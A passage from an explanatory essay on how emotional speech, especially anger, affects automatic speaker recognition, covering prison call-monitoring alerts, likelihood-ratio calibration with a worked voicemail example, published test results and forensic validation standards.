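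Real scores are much messier than the model's, but the model shows which errors to look for. Misses increase when the speaker is calm in the profile but not in the call. False matches increase when strangers share a way of speaking that moves their embeddings in the same direction. Two strangers who are both shouting are therefore more likely to be falsely matched than two who are both angry, because anger changes voices less uniformly.

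The evidence for misses is much better. Error rates are higher when neutral speech is compared with emotional speech, and the York study of altered voices found that same-speaker scores fell in a way that would cause misses at a fixed threshold, though it did not test real emotion.

The evidence on shared emotion is weak and mixed. In the podcast test by Pappagari and colleagues, the equal error rate was higher for two angry recordings than for two neutral ones. Strangers may have sounded more alike when both were angry, or each speaker may have varied more between angry recordings, and the equal error rate can't distinguish these explanations. But the York program did well on most matched altered voices, which suggests that sharing a manner of speaking doesn't make strangers score much higher.

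Researchers have asked a similar question about language. *On the influence of language similarity in non-target speaker verification trials* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that two different speakers score higher when they speak the same language than when they speak different ones. A direct test for emotion would compare different speakers' scores when both are angry and when both are calm, at one fixed threshold. Sandler and Ross recorded the emotion of both clips alongside each score and offer their results on request, so another researcher could run this test without collecting new speech.

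The assumptions behind the 4% figure are therefore unusually pessimistic together. If the target's profile comes from calm calls, the system could plausibly miss 40% of his angry calls, but angry strangers should then score no higher than calm ones. That leaves about 50 false alerts and 3 true ones, so 6% of alerts are correct. If his profile comes from angry calls, angry strangers may well cause 70 false alerts, but the system should find more of his own angry calls. With 4.75 true alerts, the share is again 6%. The system could still miss his angry calls and raise extra false alerts at the same time for other reasons, such as background voices or people talking over each other.

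### What human review adds

Staff who review an alert can listen to the call, compare it with earlier ones and check whether what the caller talks about fits the suspect. This should remove some false alerts. Review cannot catch misses, because nobody reviews a call that raised no alert. In the worst case above, two of the target's five angry calls would never reach a reviewer. A prison could estimate its miss rate only by regularly checking some calls whose speaker it already knows.

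Listeners are also not very good at matching unfamiliar emotional voices, as their 73% accuracy in Engelberg and colleagues' scream experiment suggests. If a reviewer were equally accurate with angry calls, whether or not the two voices belonged to the same speaker, 19 of the 70 false alerts would pass the review, along with 2 of the 3 true ones. The share of correct alerts would rise from 4% to about 10%, but the review would discard about one true alert in four.

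That calculation is only a rough guide. Angry speech contains words and an accent, so it should be easier to match than screams. But the software picks out strangers whose voices it rates as similar to the target's, and a human may find them similar too. A reviewer will find these pairs harder than pairs chosen at random. Reviewers may do better with prisoners they talk to every day, but that doesn't help with an outside caller whom nobody on the staff has met. Listening also offers little protection against cloned voices, which usually fooled the listeners in Barrington and colleagues' experiment.

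A reviewer who sees the suspect's name, record and computer score before listening may hear what they expect. It would be safer for someone to listen first, without knowing which call raised the alert, and for the set to include recordings of other people with similar voices. Staff should consider the prisoner's history only afterwards. That history is useful when it is specific, such as a call to the suspect's sister, but weak when it would fit many other prisoners.

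Reviewing the 73 daily alerts in the worst case would take about 12 hours at ten minutes each. According to LeoTech, staff currently review fewer than 3% of calls, and correctional staffing is at a 20-year low. Reviewers who are short of time might approve the software's matches without checking them. A prison could test for this by adding known false matches to the queue and counting how many its reviewers reject.

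An alert that passes review is still only a lead that can justify looking for more evidence. Assessing the strength of the voice evidence requires a separate forensic comparison, with a likelihood ratio. Biometric Update notes that a match could influence disciplinary investigations, housing decisions and referrals for criminal investigation. The disciplinary investigations and housing decisions may never reach a court where someone would demand that comparison.

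Mistaken identity in an investigation that uses intercepted calls can put the wrong person in custody for years. In 2016 Sudan sent Medhanie Tesfamariam Berhe, an Eritrean refugee, to Italy, where prosecutors said he was Medhanie Yehdego Mered, a people smuggler whose calls they had intercepted. Berhe had spent three years in custody when a court in Palermo ruled in July 2019 that he was not Mered. The mistake seems to have begun when investigators linked Berhe to the smuggler through phone and online contacts, not with an alert from voice software, so the case is not evidence of how often such software is wrong. But investigators held the wrong man even though they had recordings of the real smuggler's voice.

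## Weighing an emotional recording against a suspect's voice

Suppose a shopkeeper receives a voicemail in which an angry man threatens to burn her shop down. Police suspect her former business partner and have a recording of a calm interview with him. An examiner compares the two recordings with speaker recognition software and gets a rather low score. Either somebody else left the voicemail, or the partner left it and his anger lowered the score. To weigh these explanations, the examiner needs to know how other people's calm and angry recordings score against each other.

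### The two propositions

Before running any software, the examiner writes down two competing propositions. One is that the former partner left the voicemail. The other is that a different man from the relevant population left it. The relevant population is the people who could have made the call, given the undisputed facts. If both sides accept that the caller is a man with a Yorkshire accent, the relevant population is men with Yorkshire accents, and the suspect's Yorkshire accent is not evidence against him.

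Nobody disputes the caller's anger either, so it belongs in both propositions. The alternative to "the partner left this message while angry" is "another man left this message while angry". This wording determines which recordings the examiner needs later.

The likelihood ratio (LR) compares how well the two propositions explain the score s:

LR = p(s | same speaker) / p(s | different speakers).

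Here p is how common scores close to s are among pairs of recordings of each kind. The ratio is 100 if such scores are 100 times as common when one person made both recordings, and 0.01 if they are 100 times as common when two different people made them. A ratio of 1 favours neither side.

*From understanding to justifying* words the examiner's question in much the same way, and adds that in most comparisons a linguist still listens to the recordings and measures them. Yang and colleagues cite a survey of 39 practitioners in 23 countries, published in 2019. About 41% used automatic systems, all in combination with human analysis. A linguist without software must assess the same angry voicemail under the same two propositions, but has no score to put into the formula.

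### Judging the recordings

The examiner then checks whether each recording has enough usable speech. A one-minute voicemail may have only eight seconds left after the examiner removes pauses, sobs, screams and other people's voices.

In *Validation of an embedding-based forensic voice comparison system using short speech samples*, Wang, Zhang and Chan (2026) measured how much the length of a speech sample matters. They ran an ECAPA-TDNN system on realistic recordings of 90 Cantonese speakers and 90 speakers of Northeast Mandarin. With two seconds of speech, the log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr) was as high as 0.70 for Cantonese and 0.88 for Mandarin, not far from the 1 that a useless system would score. The best results, with 19 or 20 seconds, were 0.11 for Cantonese and 0.17 for Mandarin. Most of the improvement came in the first ten seconds. Nobody has repeated this with angry speech, which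 probably needs longer samples.

Next, the examiner should describe the speaker's emotional state, mostly by writing down what is audible. "Shouting, fast, voice cracks on the last words" is more useful than "angry", because another person can check it and look for reference recordings that sound similar. "Angry" also doesn't distinguish hot anger from cold anger.

There is no objective scale for emotion. Keith, in *Emotions Affecting Voice Recognition in Criminal Cases*, describes a small study that used emotion labels three people had given to speech in a collection of podcasts. An examiner can similarly ask several colleagues to describe the emotion in the voicemail separately. They should not have read the police file, since a note about a furious former partner would probably make the caller sound angrier to them. If they disagree, the examiner should keep the differing descriptions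 and check later whether the choice between them changes the result.

Measurements can help, but the phone line may distort them. *Revisiting the speaker discriminatory power of vowel formant frequencies* (Cavalcanti, Eriksson and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which researchers recorded the same speech directly and over a mobile phone. The first formant averaged 29% higher in the phone recording. Shouting also raises the first formant, so an examiner who compared a phone call with a directly recorded interview could mistake the line's effect for shouting.

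A caller's emotional state may also change during a message. If the man on the voicemail talks fairly calmly for 15 seconds before he loses his temper, the examiner can compare those 15 seconds separately. This leaves less speech to compare but reduces the emotion mismatch, which is probably worthwhile if the calm part lasts at least ten seconds or so.

### From a score to a likelihood ratio

The examiner needs recordings of other people, called a reference population, to establish which scores are typical for same-speaker pairs and for different-speaker pairs. Calibration uses those scores to convert the case score into a likelihood ratio.

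Many forensic programs compare embeddings using PLDA (probabilistic linear discriminant analysis), a statistical method whose scores can go well above 1, the maximum for cosine scores. In an invented example, the voicemail and the interview score 4. The examiner first calibrates on pairs of calm recordings. Same-speaker pairs average 10, different-speaker pairs average 0, and each set of scores follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 2.

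A score of 4 is three standard deviations below the same-speaker average, where the curve has fallen to e^(−4.5), or 0.011, of its peak. It is two standard deviations above the different-speaker average, where that curve has fallen to e^(−2), or 0.135. Both curves have the same width and so the same peak height, which means that

LR = 0.011 / 0.135 = 0.08.

That is about 12 to 1 in favour of different speakers. But the examiner based this ratio on how often two calm recordings of one man score 4, and the voicemail isn't calm.

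So the examiner calibrates again, on pairs in which one recording is neutral and the other angry. Different-speaker pairs still average 0, but same-speaker pairs now average only 4. The score in the case is exactly what one man's calm and angry recordings usually get, and

LR = 1 / 0.135 = 7.4.

The same two recordings with the same score now favour the same speaker by 7.4 to 1.

To find out which calibration is better, a researcher needs many pairs whose speakers are known, and a way of penalising misleading ratios. Cllr does this. Its formula, as given in *Multi-parametric analysis of speech timing in inter-talker identical twin pairs*, is

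Cllr = ½ × [ average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-speaker pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-speaker pairs ].

A ratio of 1 costs log₂ 2 = 1 whoever is speaking. A ratio that strongly supports the truth costs almost nothing, while one that strongly supports the wrong side costs a lot. These are the penalties for the score of 4:

| Calibrated on | LR | Penalty if the speaker is the same | Penalty if the speakers differ |
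|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral pairs | 0.08 | 3.72 | 0.11 |
| Neutral–angry pairs | 7.4 | 0.18 | 3.07 |

The second calibration does better on average because strangers rarely score as high as 4, while half of all calm–angry pairs from the same man do. But if a stranger left the voicemail and happened to score 4, the second calibration would be the misleading one.

The logarithm of the likelihood ratio in this example follows a straight line:

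calibrated on neutral pairs: ln LR = 2.5 × (s − 5)

calibrated on neutral–angry pairs: ln LR = s − 2.

Examiners often fit a line like this directly to the reference scores using logistic regression. Each calibration has a dividing point where the ratio is 1, and a score below it counts as evidence that the two recordings are of different people. For the neutral pairs, that point is a score of 5, which is too high for this case because about 69% of one man's calm–angry pairs would fall below it. With the second calibration, 16% of those pairs would fall below the dividing point.

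The first line is also too steep, so it exaggerates the strength of the evidence. At a score of 0, it would give about 270,000 to 1 in favor of different speakers, while the second line would give only 7.4 to 1. One man's calm and angry recordings score 0 or less about 2% of the time, so 270,000 to 1 would be far too high.

Calibration can't change the order of the pairs, because both lines rise with the score. If a stranger's recording scored higher than the suspect's own, it still does after calibration. The same-speaker and different-speaker averages are 10 points apart for calm pairs, which gives an EER of 0.6%. For calm–angry pairs they are only 4 points apart, and the EER is 16% whichever line the examiner uses. Averaged over many calm–angry pairs, Cllr would fall from 2.6 with the neutral calibration to 0.51 with the matched one, still far above the 0.02 that this imaginary system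 achieves on calm speech.

### A test on angry and frightened voices

Real results are surprisingly similar to the invented ones. In *Evaluation of a forensic automatic speaker recognition system with emotional speech recordings*, Essery, Harrison and Hughes (2023) ran Phonexia Voice Inspector, a forensic x-vector program, on neutral, angry and fearful speech by 28 male actors from the CREMA-D collection. For each emotion, they joined each man's 12 sentences and cut the result in half, to use one half as the known recording and the other as the questioned one. Each half had roughly 9 to 13 seconds of speech.

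They set up 37 conditions, each with a different combination of emotions in the case recordings and in the reference population. Every condition had 28 same-speaker pairs and 756 different-speaker pairs. To calibrate a pair, they left out the scores of the speakers involved and fitted a line to the scores of the remaining men. These are the main results. The four columns in the middle give Cllr for different kinds of reference pairs, and a dash marks a combination that the researchers did not test:

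| Known / questioned recording | Both neutral | Both angry | Both fearful | Same emotions as in the case | EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral / neutral | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0% |
| Angry / angry | 0.18 | 0.10 | – | 0.10 | 3% |
| Fearful / fearful | 0.31 | – | 0.29 | 0.29 | 7% |
| Neutral / angry | 2.04 | 4.32 | – | 0.51 | 14% |
| Angry / neutral | 1.38 | 2.98 | – | 0.40 | 11–14% |
| Neutral / fearful | 2.69 | – | 1.64 | 0.59 | 12–18% |
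| Fearful / neutral | 1.36 | – | 0.84 | 0.50 | 13–14% |
| Angry / fearful | 1.43 | 3.06 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 18% |
| Fearful / angry | 1.00 | 2.20 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 14% |

The fourth row is the shopkeeper's case, with a neutral interview and an angry message. An examiner who calibrated on neutral pairs would get a Cllr of 2.04, twice as bad as reporting nothing. Calibrating on neutral–angry reference pairs lowered the Cllr to 0.51, while the EER stayed at 14%.

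Researchers often split Cllr into two parts to separate these effects. Cllr-min is the lowest Cllr that any recalibration of the same scores could reach, so it measures how well the scores separate speakers. *Validation of an ECAPA-TDNN system for Forensic Automatic Speaker Recognition* (2023) defines the other part, calibration loss, as Cllr minus Cllr-min. For the neutral–angry pairs, the matched reference population reduced the calibration loss from 1.63 to 0.08, but Cllr-min stayed at about 0.4, compared with 0.01 for neutral pairs. Good calibration therefore stopped the program from giving wildly misleading ratios, but it did not recover the speaker information lost to the mismatch.

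The worst reference population for a neutral–angry case was one in which both recordings were angry, with a Cllr of 4.32. An examiner might easily make this mistake by searching for "angry reference data" and calibrating on whatever turned up. The result may be poor because angry strangers score higher against each other than calm ones do, which would raise the dividing point even further. This is only a guess, because Essery and colleagues don't report average scores.

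The opposite mistake, using reference pairs that mixed neutral with angry speech when both case recordings were angry, raised Cllr from 0.10 to between 0.87 and 0.97. The mixed pairs would lead an examiner to expect low scores even when both recordings came from the same man, so a stranger's middling score could look like a match. Allowing for an emotional mismatch where there is none may therefore hurt an innocent suspect. When the two case recordings did differ in emotion, swapping the order of the emotions in the mixed reference pairs made little difference, changing Cllr by less than 0.08.

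These EERs are imprecise because they rest on only 28 same-speaker pairs, so a single miss moves the miss rate by 3.6 percentage points. An EER of 14% amounts to about four missed men, and one of 18% to about five. Four misses in 28 are compatible with a true miss rate from about 4% to 33%. The researchers fitted a slightly different calibration line for each pair, which can reorder a few close scores. This causes the small changes in EER within a row, which are not a real effect of calibration.

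The exact Cllr values above 1 in the table are not very reliable, although the general pattern holds in every mismatched row. With neutral reference pairs, Cllr was 2.69 when the known recording was neutral and the questioned one fearful, but 1.36 when the emotions were swapped. Standard PLDA scoring gives the same result whichever recording comes first. The two rows therefore differ only in which half of the sentences each man spoke neutrally and which half he spoke fearfully, and that was enough to halve Cllr.

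The choice of speakers probably affected the results too. The researchers left out 20 of CREMA-D's 48 men. They excluded men whose neutral voices were unlike the others', who acted the emotion in an unusual way, or who sounded much the same as when they were neutral. Excluding men who barely changed makes the mismatch look worse than it would be for men in general. Excluding unusual performances makes the remaining men more alike, which should make a matched reference population work better than it would in a case. The reference recordings also had the same sentences and recording conditions as the test recordings, which no examiner will have. The Cllr of 0.51 is therefore better read as close to the best that matched calibration could do for this program than as an estimate of how it would perform on the voicemail.

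### Other evidence

Abed and Sztahó (2023), in *Effects of emotional speech on forensic voice comparison using deep speaker embeddings*, did something closer to ordinary practice, because they calibrated on a separate collection of speech. They recorded 38 Hungarian volunteers, 20 women and 18 men, saying three sentences in eight emotional states in a quiet office. Two networks, an x-vector system and ECAPA-TDNN, produced the embeddings. The researchers fitted the calibration to ForVoice120+, a Hungarian collection made for forensic research, and used the same calibration for every emotion. These are their results when the known recording was neutral:

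| Questioned recording | x-vector EER | x-vector Cllr | ECAPA-TDNN EER | ECAPA-TDNN Cllr | ECAPA-TDNN Cllr-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 7.8% | 0.40 | 2.7% | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Sad | 10.8% | 0.54 | 3.1% | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Disgusted | 12.9% | 0.71 | 4.3% | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Joyful | 11.5% | 0.63 | 4.6% | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Surprised | 11.8% | 0.65 | 4.7% | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Excited | 12.8% | 0.85 | 4.8% | 0.33 | 0.13 |
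| Angry | 15.1% | 1.23 | 5.2% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Fearful | 10.8% | 0.70 | 5.4% | 0.37 | 0.17 |

Anger roughly doubled ECAPA-TDNN's EER but quadrupled its Cllr. About 60% of the Cllr for angry speech was calibration loss, which a better reference population might have removed. That agrees with Essery and colleagues, although Abed and Sztahó never tried a matched calibration. The two studies disagree about which emotion gives the higher Cllr when the known recording is neutral and the calibration is fixed. It was anger in the Hungarian test and fear in the American one. I would not draw any conclusion from this difference because there were so few speakers.

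The Hungarian error rates are lower overall, but they come from an easier test. Abed and Sztahó compared all possible pairs of recordings, so just over half of the different-speaker pairs would have consisted of a man and a woman, whereas Essery and colleagues used only men who sounded fairly similar.

One set of the Hungarian figures can't be right. When the known recordings covered all emotions, Abed and Sztahó report a Cllr of about 9.9 for ECAPA-TDNN, with an EER of only 3% to 5%. For angry speech they give an EER of 4.5% and a Cllr-min of 0.78. A system with that EER can't have a Cllr-min above about 0.26, because sorting the scores into "high" and "low" would be enough to achieve that. The printed formula for Cllr also lacks its logarithm, presumably a misprint, since Cllr could never fall below 1 without it.

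In the York study of altered voices, Hughes and colleagues found a Cllr-min of only 0.07 but a calibration loss of 0.91 when both recordings were whispered. The program could tell the whispering men apart very well, but its likelihood ratios were almost useless because the calibration speech was all in a normal voice. The researchers expect better-matched calibration data to help with the other altered voices too, but they did not test this.

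Newer studies have not established how well matched calibration works on emotional speech. Kamel and colleagues reported no likelihood ratios in 2026, and nobody can calculate them without the scores for individual pairs.

### Finding a closer known recording

A better reference population improves only the calibration, while a known recording with the same emotion as the questioned one can also restore some of the lost discrimination. In the test by Essery and colleagues, comparing two angry recordings gave a Cllr of 0.18 even with a neutral reference population, while comparing a neutral recording with an angry one gave 0.51 with the best reference population available. Abed and Sztahó also found that matching emotions helped. ECAPA-TDNN's EER was 2.6% when both recordings had the same emotion, about as good as for neutral speech alone, and 4.6% when the emotions differed. But both studies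 used acted speech, and Pappagari and colleagues found no such advantage for anger in podcasts.

It is still worth asking the police for other recordings of the former partner. He may have left other angry voicemails that he admits to, or lost his temper in front of an officer's body camera. Even a calm phone call to a friend could help. Cavalcanti and colleagues point out that intercepted calls are usually conversations with someone familiar, while an interview is a conversation with a stranger. They recorded 20 Brazilian men in both situations on the same day, with the same good microphones, and compared their vowel formants. All four formants separated the men less well when one recording was a phone conversation and the other an interview. A linguist therefore can't avoid the mismatch by measuring formants instead of using speaker recognition software.

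Somebody has to establish who is speaking on a new known recording without relying on the voice, or the comparison becomes circular. Asking the suspect to act angry is a poor substitute for real anger, because he may act badly or deliberately sound unlike the voicemail. The examiner should also choose the recording by its length, quality and manner of speaking before seeing any scores. Trying five recordings and keeping the one with the highest score would make almost anyone look more like the caller.

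### Finding a reference population

For the shopkeeper's case, the ideal reference population would be men with the caller's accent, each recorded once in a calm police interview and once while leaving an angry voicemail. The same-speaker curve comes from comparing each man's two recordings, so a collection with calm recordings of some men and angry recordings of others could supply only the different-speaker curve.

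Wang and colleagues varied the number of speakers from 20 to 60 and found that it mattered much less than the length of the recordings, although calibration was less stable with fewer than 30 speakers, especially on short samples. With small sets, an examiner can use a more cautious calibration method. Hughes and colleagues, who had only 20 calibration speakers, chose a statistical model that moves likelihood ratios towards 1 when the data leave more uncertainty.

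It is still very hard to find thirty men with the right accent who have been recorded both calm and angry over the right kind of phone line. Cenceschi, Meluzzi and Dani argue in the conference abstracts of the international association of forensic phoneticians (IAFPA, 2026) that Italian examiners rarely have a suitable reference population, even before considering emotion. Accents vary widely across Italy, and nobody can build a new collection of recordings within the time limits of a trial. The researchers warn that software will produce a precise-looking number even without a suitable reference population.

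The effect of a phone line is much easier to add to a recording than anger is. Njegovec (2025), in *Forensic Automatic Speaker Recognition*, ran clean recordings through the audio compression used by phones and compared the results with real telephone intercepts, to see whether the processed speech could serve for calibration. An examiner could in principle process acted angry speech the same way, which would match at least the phone line. Koditala and colleagues converted neutral sentences into angry ones, but only to train a network. Using converted speech for calibration would depend on whether it shifts the scores as much as real anger does, which is unknown.

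Fully synthetic voices have a similar limitation. In the same IAFPA abstracts, Milne, Driscoll and Lawrie-Munro report that synthetic speech reproduced the relative effects of changing the phone line or the language, but its scores varied less than those of real speech. They don't regard synthetic speech as a substitute for real recordings in casework. If the reference scores varied too little, the curves would be too narrow and the likelihood ratios too extreme.

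An examiner will therefore usually have to compromise, perhaps by choosing between calm speakers with the right accent and angry actors with the wrong one. No study has directly compared the errors these two choices introduce. It is sensible to calibrate with each set and compare the likelihood ratios. In the invented example, a score above 5 supports the same speaker under both calibrations and a score below 2 supports different speakers under both, although the strength of the evidence varies enormously. Between 2 and 5, the direction of the evidence depends on whether the examiner has allowed for anger.

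Mistaking one emotion for another could also matter, but the published tests don't show how much. An examiner who heard fear in an angry voice would calibrate a neutral–angry case on neutral–fearful pairs, and Essery et al. never tested this. If the colleagues who described the voicemail were split between anger and fear, the examiner should run the comparison with both calibrations and disclose both results.

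### Declining the comparison

The examiner should decline to give a number if the voicemail consists of two shouted words, or mostly of screaming, because no choice of reference population will make up for the missing speech. The same applies if the caller is plainly shouting and the only available reference recordings are calm. The tests suggest that a number given in that case could be worse than none, and that it would usually err towards "different speakers".

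An examiner also has reason to decline when the likelihood ratio is below 1 with one reference population and above 1 with another that is equally reasonable. Averaging 0.08 and 7.4 would produce a plausible-looking figure that describes neither population. The examiner could instead explain that the result depends on how much the suspect's voice changes when he is angry, which nobody has measured. If the police later find an angry recording that is certainly his, the examiner can resume the comparison.

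An examiner who declines to give a number can sometimes still give an opinion. Yang and colleagues accept a likelihood ratio expressed in words where the data can't support a calculation, provided that the examiner sets out the reasoning and the uncertainty. For instance, a linguist might notice that the caller and the suspect share an unusual pronunciation that is still recognisable despite the shouting. But an opinion in words requires the same knowledge of how anger changes voices as a numerical one.

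## Testing a system under the conditions of the case

Calibrating on matched recordings should produce sensible likelihood ratios, but the examiner has to test the system to find out whether it does. To validate the system, the examiner runs all of it on pairs of recordings that resemble the pair in the case and whose speakers are known, then compares the results with the truth. *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021) describes how to do this. Thirteen researchers and practitioners agreed on the text, including staff of the German and Dutch national forensic laboratories. It covers only systems that produce numerical likelihood ratios for court, so its advice doesn't apply to a prison's search of monitored calls.

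### Setting up the test

The examiner begins by listing everything about the two recordings that could affect the scores. In the shopkeeper's case, the voicemail might be 15 seconds of a man with a Yorkshire accent shouting into a mobile phone, and the interview might be calm speech recorded in an echoing room four months later. In every test pair, as in calibration, one recording should resemble the voicemail and the other the interview.

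A laboratory can test conditions it often meets, such as two calm phone calls, in advance and reuse the results. If a new case falls between two sets of tested conditions, Morrison and colleagues allow the examiner to estimate performance from both, with an explanation. This is reasonable for a 15-second recording when the laboratory has tested 10 and 20 seconds, but harder to defend for anger, which has no such scale. Without a suitable earlier test, the examiner has to collect new recordings or stop.

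Suppose the examiner finds 30 men who have each left an angry phone message and given a calm interview. Comparing each man's interview with his own message gives 30 same-speaker pairs, and comparing it with the other 29 men's messages gives 30 × 29 = 870 different-speaker pairs. The system must have no information about which pairs come from the same speaker.

The system must also not have been trained or calibrated on recordings of these men. Otherwise it would do better on them than on a new suspect. Few laboratories have enough suitable speakers for separate calibration and test groups, so many use cross-validation, as Essery and colleagues did. When they test each pair, they leave its speakers out of the calibration. The examiner should also not change the system after seeing the final results. Trying several settings on the 30 men and reporting the best one would make the system look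 better than it is.

### Reading the results

Morrison and colleagues ask for two things in every validation report: the Cllr and a Tippett plot, a graph of all the likelihood ratios from the test. One curve gives the share of same-speaker pairs with a ratio at or below each value, and the other gives the share of different-speaker pairs with a ratio at or above it. These are points on the curves for the invented scores in the shopkeeper's case, using the two calibrations worked out earlier:

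| Likelihood ratio | Same speaker, at or below (neutral–angry calibration) | Different speakers, at or above (neutral–angry calibration) | Same speaker, at or below (neutral calibration) | Different speakers, at or above (neutral calibration) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05% | 90% | 34% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 56% | 52% | 2% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 69% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 56% | 2% | 83% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 90% | 0.05% | 92% | 0.03% |

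With the neutral–angry calibration, the curves cross at a ratio of 1, as they should here. With the neutral calibration, they cross at about 1/1,800, a sign that the ratios are generally too low. The ratios are also too spread out. An examiner who sees either problem should not compare the recordings in the case until a better calibration has removed it.

The examiner should decide what counts as a pass before running the test. Morrison and colleagues argue that the only logical limit for Cllr is 1. A weak but well-calibrated system gives ratios close to 1, and these can still be useful because ratios from independent pieces of evidence multiply, so three ratios of 4 give 64. By this rule, the program that Essery and colleagues tested passes on neutral–angry pairs with matched calibration (0.51) and fails with neutral calibration (2.04). A Cllr below 1 doesn't guarantee good calibration,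 so the examiner also needs the plot.

The plot also provides a check on the final answer. If the test produced ratios between 1/1,000 and 100 and the case produces 10,000, something has probably gone wrong, perhaps because the test recordings don't resemble those in the case. Morrison and colleagues consider a value just outside the tested range reasonable.

A Cllr limit of 1 is lenient when the test is small. If the system made no misses on 30 men, its true miss rate could still be about 10%. The 870 different-speaker pairs also provide less information than 870 independent pairs would, because each man appears in 58 of them. An examiner can show the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing 30 men at random from the group, allowing the same man to be picked more than once in each draw, and recalculating Cllr each time. A careful examiner could require nearly all of those values to be below 1,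 which is stricter than the consensus.

The likelihood ratio would also have been different if the same people had made other recordings. Some researchers report this variation as a 95% credible interval in orders of magnitude, or powers of ten. An interval of ±0.6 means that a ratio of 100 could easily have been 25 or 400.

### Emotion in the standards

In an appendix that is not part of the agreed recommendations, Morrison and colleagues list emotions, vocal effort, mental load and physical stress among the conditions that change how a person speaks, and note that moderately raised vocal effort is common in casework. The recommendations themselves require test recordings to reflect the conditions of the case, so an examiner who accepts the appendix has to match emotion as well.

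The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) issued guidelines on automatic speaker recognition in 2015. Klug, Jessen and colleagues report in *Collection and analysis of multi-condition audio recordings for forensic automatic speaker recognition* that the guidelines call for tests on recordings that match casework, taken from earlier cases where possible. Recordings from earlier cases work well for testing emotional speech, because real threats are hard to find anywhere else. ISO 21043, the international standard for forensic science, applies to every discipline from DNA to handwriting, so a voice laboratory that follows it still has to decide which conditions to test.

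The most detailed guidance on emotion is American, in OSAC's *Issues in Data Processing and Relevant Population Selection* (2022). OSAC, the Organization of Scientific Area Committees for Forensic Science, develops forensic standards in the United States. Its speaker recognition group rated how much each condition harms automatic systems:

| Condition | Rated harm |
|---|---|
| Soft or loud speech | Generally low, perhaps moderate at the extremes |
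| Whispering | High |
| Shouting | High |
| Speech raised over noise | High |
| Situational stress | Low to high, depending on the situation |
| Emotion | Unassessed |

The rating for shouting rests largely on analogy with screams and loud speech, because there were few studies of shouting itself. OSAC left emotion unrated even though practitioners consider it important. In a 2017 survey of forensic speaker recognition experts, emotional and cognitive stress ranked first in importance among 27 conditions, and emotion and vocal effort were in the top ten. Only 16 of at least 49 invited experts replied, so the exact order means little. The guidance predates the test by Essery and colleagues, which would now support at least a provisional rating for emotion.

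OSAC suggests dividing a recording by emotion and matching each part to similar reference speech, or using only the neutral part. It warns that an examiner who chooses the parts may be biased without noticing. If there are no representative recordings, it advises ending the examination.

This is guidance rather than a formal standard. OSAC's *Standard Guide to the Forensic Speaker Recognition Landscape* (2024) describes the available methods without recommending any, and states that vocal effort raises pitch and that a linguist must allow for it. OSAC's Speaker Recognition Subcommittee lists two registered documents on its web page, this guide and one on recording interviews, along with another under development on collecting datasets. An older copy of the page also listed planned standards on validation and on mismatched conditions, but neither is on the current list of standards.

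### Results on recordings like those in real cases

The best-known shared test is forensic_eval_01. Its organisers gave laboratories recordings that reflected the conditions of one real case and asked them to test the systems they already used. Morrison and Enzinger (2019), in *Multi-laboratory evaluation of forensic voice comparison systems*, brought the results together. These are the figures for the best version of each system, from the oldest technology to the newest:

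| System | Type | Cllr | Cllr-min | EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batvox 3.1 | Older statistical model | 0.593 | 0.396 | 12.6% |
| MSR toolbox | Older statistical model | 0.576 | 0.444 | 13.9% |
| MSR toolbox | i-vector | 0.449 | 0.301 | 8.5% |
| Batvox 4.1 | i-vector | 0.365 | 0.317 | 9.6% |
| Nuance 9.2 | i-vector | 0.285 | 0.161 | 4.7% |
| VOCALISE 2017B | i-vector | 0.267 | 0.239 | 7.0% |
| Phonexia XL3 | i-vector with neural network | 0.294 | 0.231 | 6.6% |
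| Nuance 11.1 | i-vector with neural network | 0.255 | 0.124 | 3.1% |
| VOCALISE 2019A | x-vector | 0.246 | 0.189 | 5.3% |
| Phonexia BETA4 | x-vector | 0.208 | 0.098 | 2.2% |

All ten systems had a Cllr below the limit of 1, and newer technology mostly did better. Systems also improved when laboratories adjusted them with recordings from the case conditions, and using more of these recordings gave better results. Calibration was still a weak point. Calibration loss made up more than half of the best system's Cllr, and Morrison and Enzinger trace the problem in the Phonexia systems to how those systems adjusted their scores. For five of the ten systems, the credible intervals exceeded one order of magnitude, so a ratio of 100 could have been below 10 or above 1,000.

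The table slightly overstates performance, because choosing the best version of a system after the test favours lucky results. It also covers only one case. Essery and colleagues found an EER of 14% when they compared neutral with angry speech using another x-vector program from Phonexia, so the 2.2% figure can't be used to predict the error rate for an angry voicemail. More recent systems may do better on both kinds of recording.

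Recordings from real investigations are harder to obtain. Between 2019 and 2021, Klug and colleagues collected some from the archive of Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office. The office had previously tested only phone conversations between men speaking German. Over the previous 15 years, only 10–20% of its speaker comparison cases had been suitable for automatic comparison, and the share had recently fallen as voice messages, videos and recordings from bugged rooms replaced phone intercepts.

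Klug and colleagues originally accepted a wide range of recordings, and the EER was poor. They then removed the kinds that lowered performance, including emotional, tired and drunk speech, and cut screaming, whispering and laughter from the recordings they kept. This left 20 men for comparing voice messages with each other, but only 7 for comparing voice messages with phone calls. Removing emotional speech was reasonable for a first test of voice messages, but it means that this set can't be used to assess an angry voicemail, even though it consists of real police recordings.

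Another German police collection does include some raised vocal effort and emotional involvement, though its compilers avoided severe cases. Jessen, Konrat and Horn, in *Voice comparison analysis of forensic recordings using the VoiceSauce program*, used it to compare 22 men by acoustic measures of voice quality. Most EERs were between 30% and 40%, and Cllr never fell below 0.8. An earlier study led by Vincent Hughes found average EERs of about 15–20% for similar combinations of measures over mostly simulated phone lines. That study also used longer stretches of speech, recorded on one occasion, so simulation may not explain the whole difference. Neither result applies to speaker embeddings, which draw on much more of the signal, but real calls are likely to be harder to compare than simulated ones.

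### The New South Wales tax-fraud case

In 2012 an Australian court tried a woman accused of filing false tax returns through an automated phone line. An expert for the prosecution compared the calls with a police interview, concentrating on pitch and on the vowel in the word "no", which the caller used often. She reported "substantial support" for other evidence that the defendant had made the calls. The court admitted her evidence although she gave no test results to show how often her method was right.

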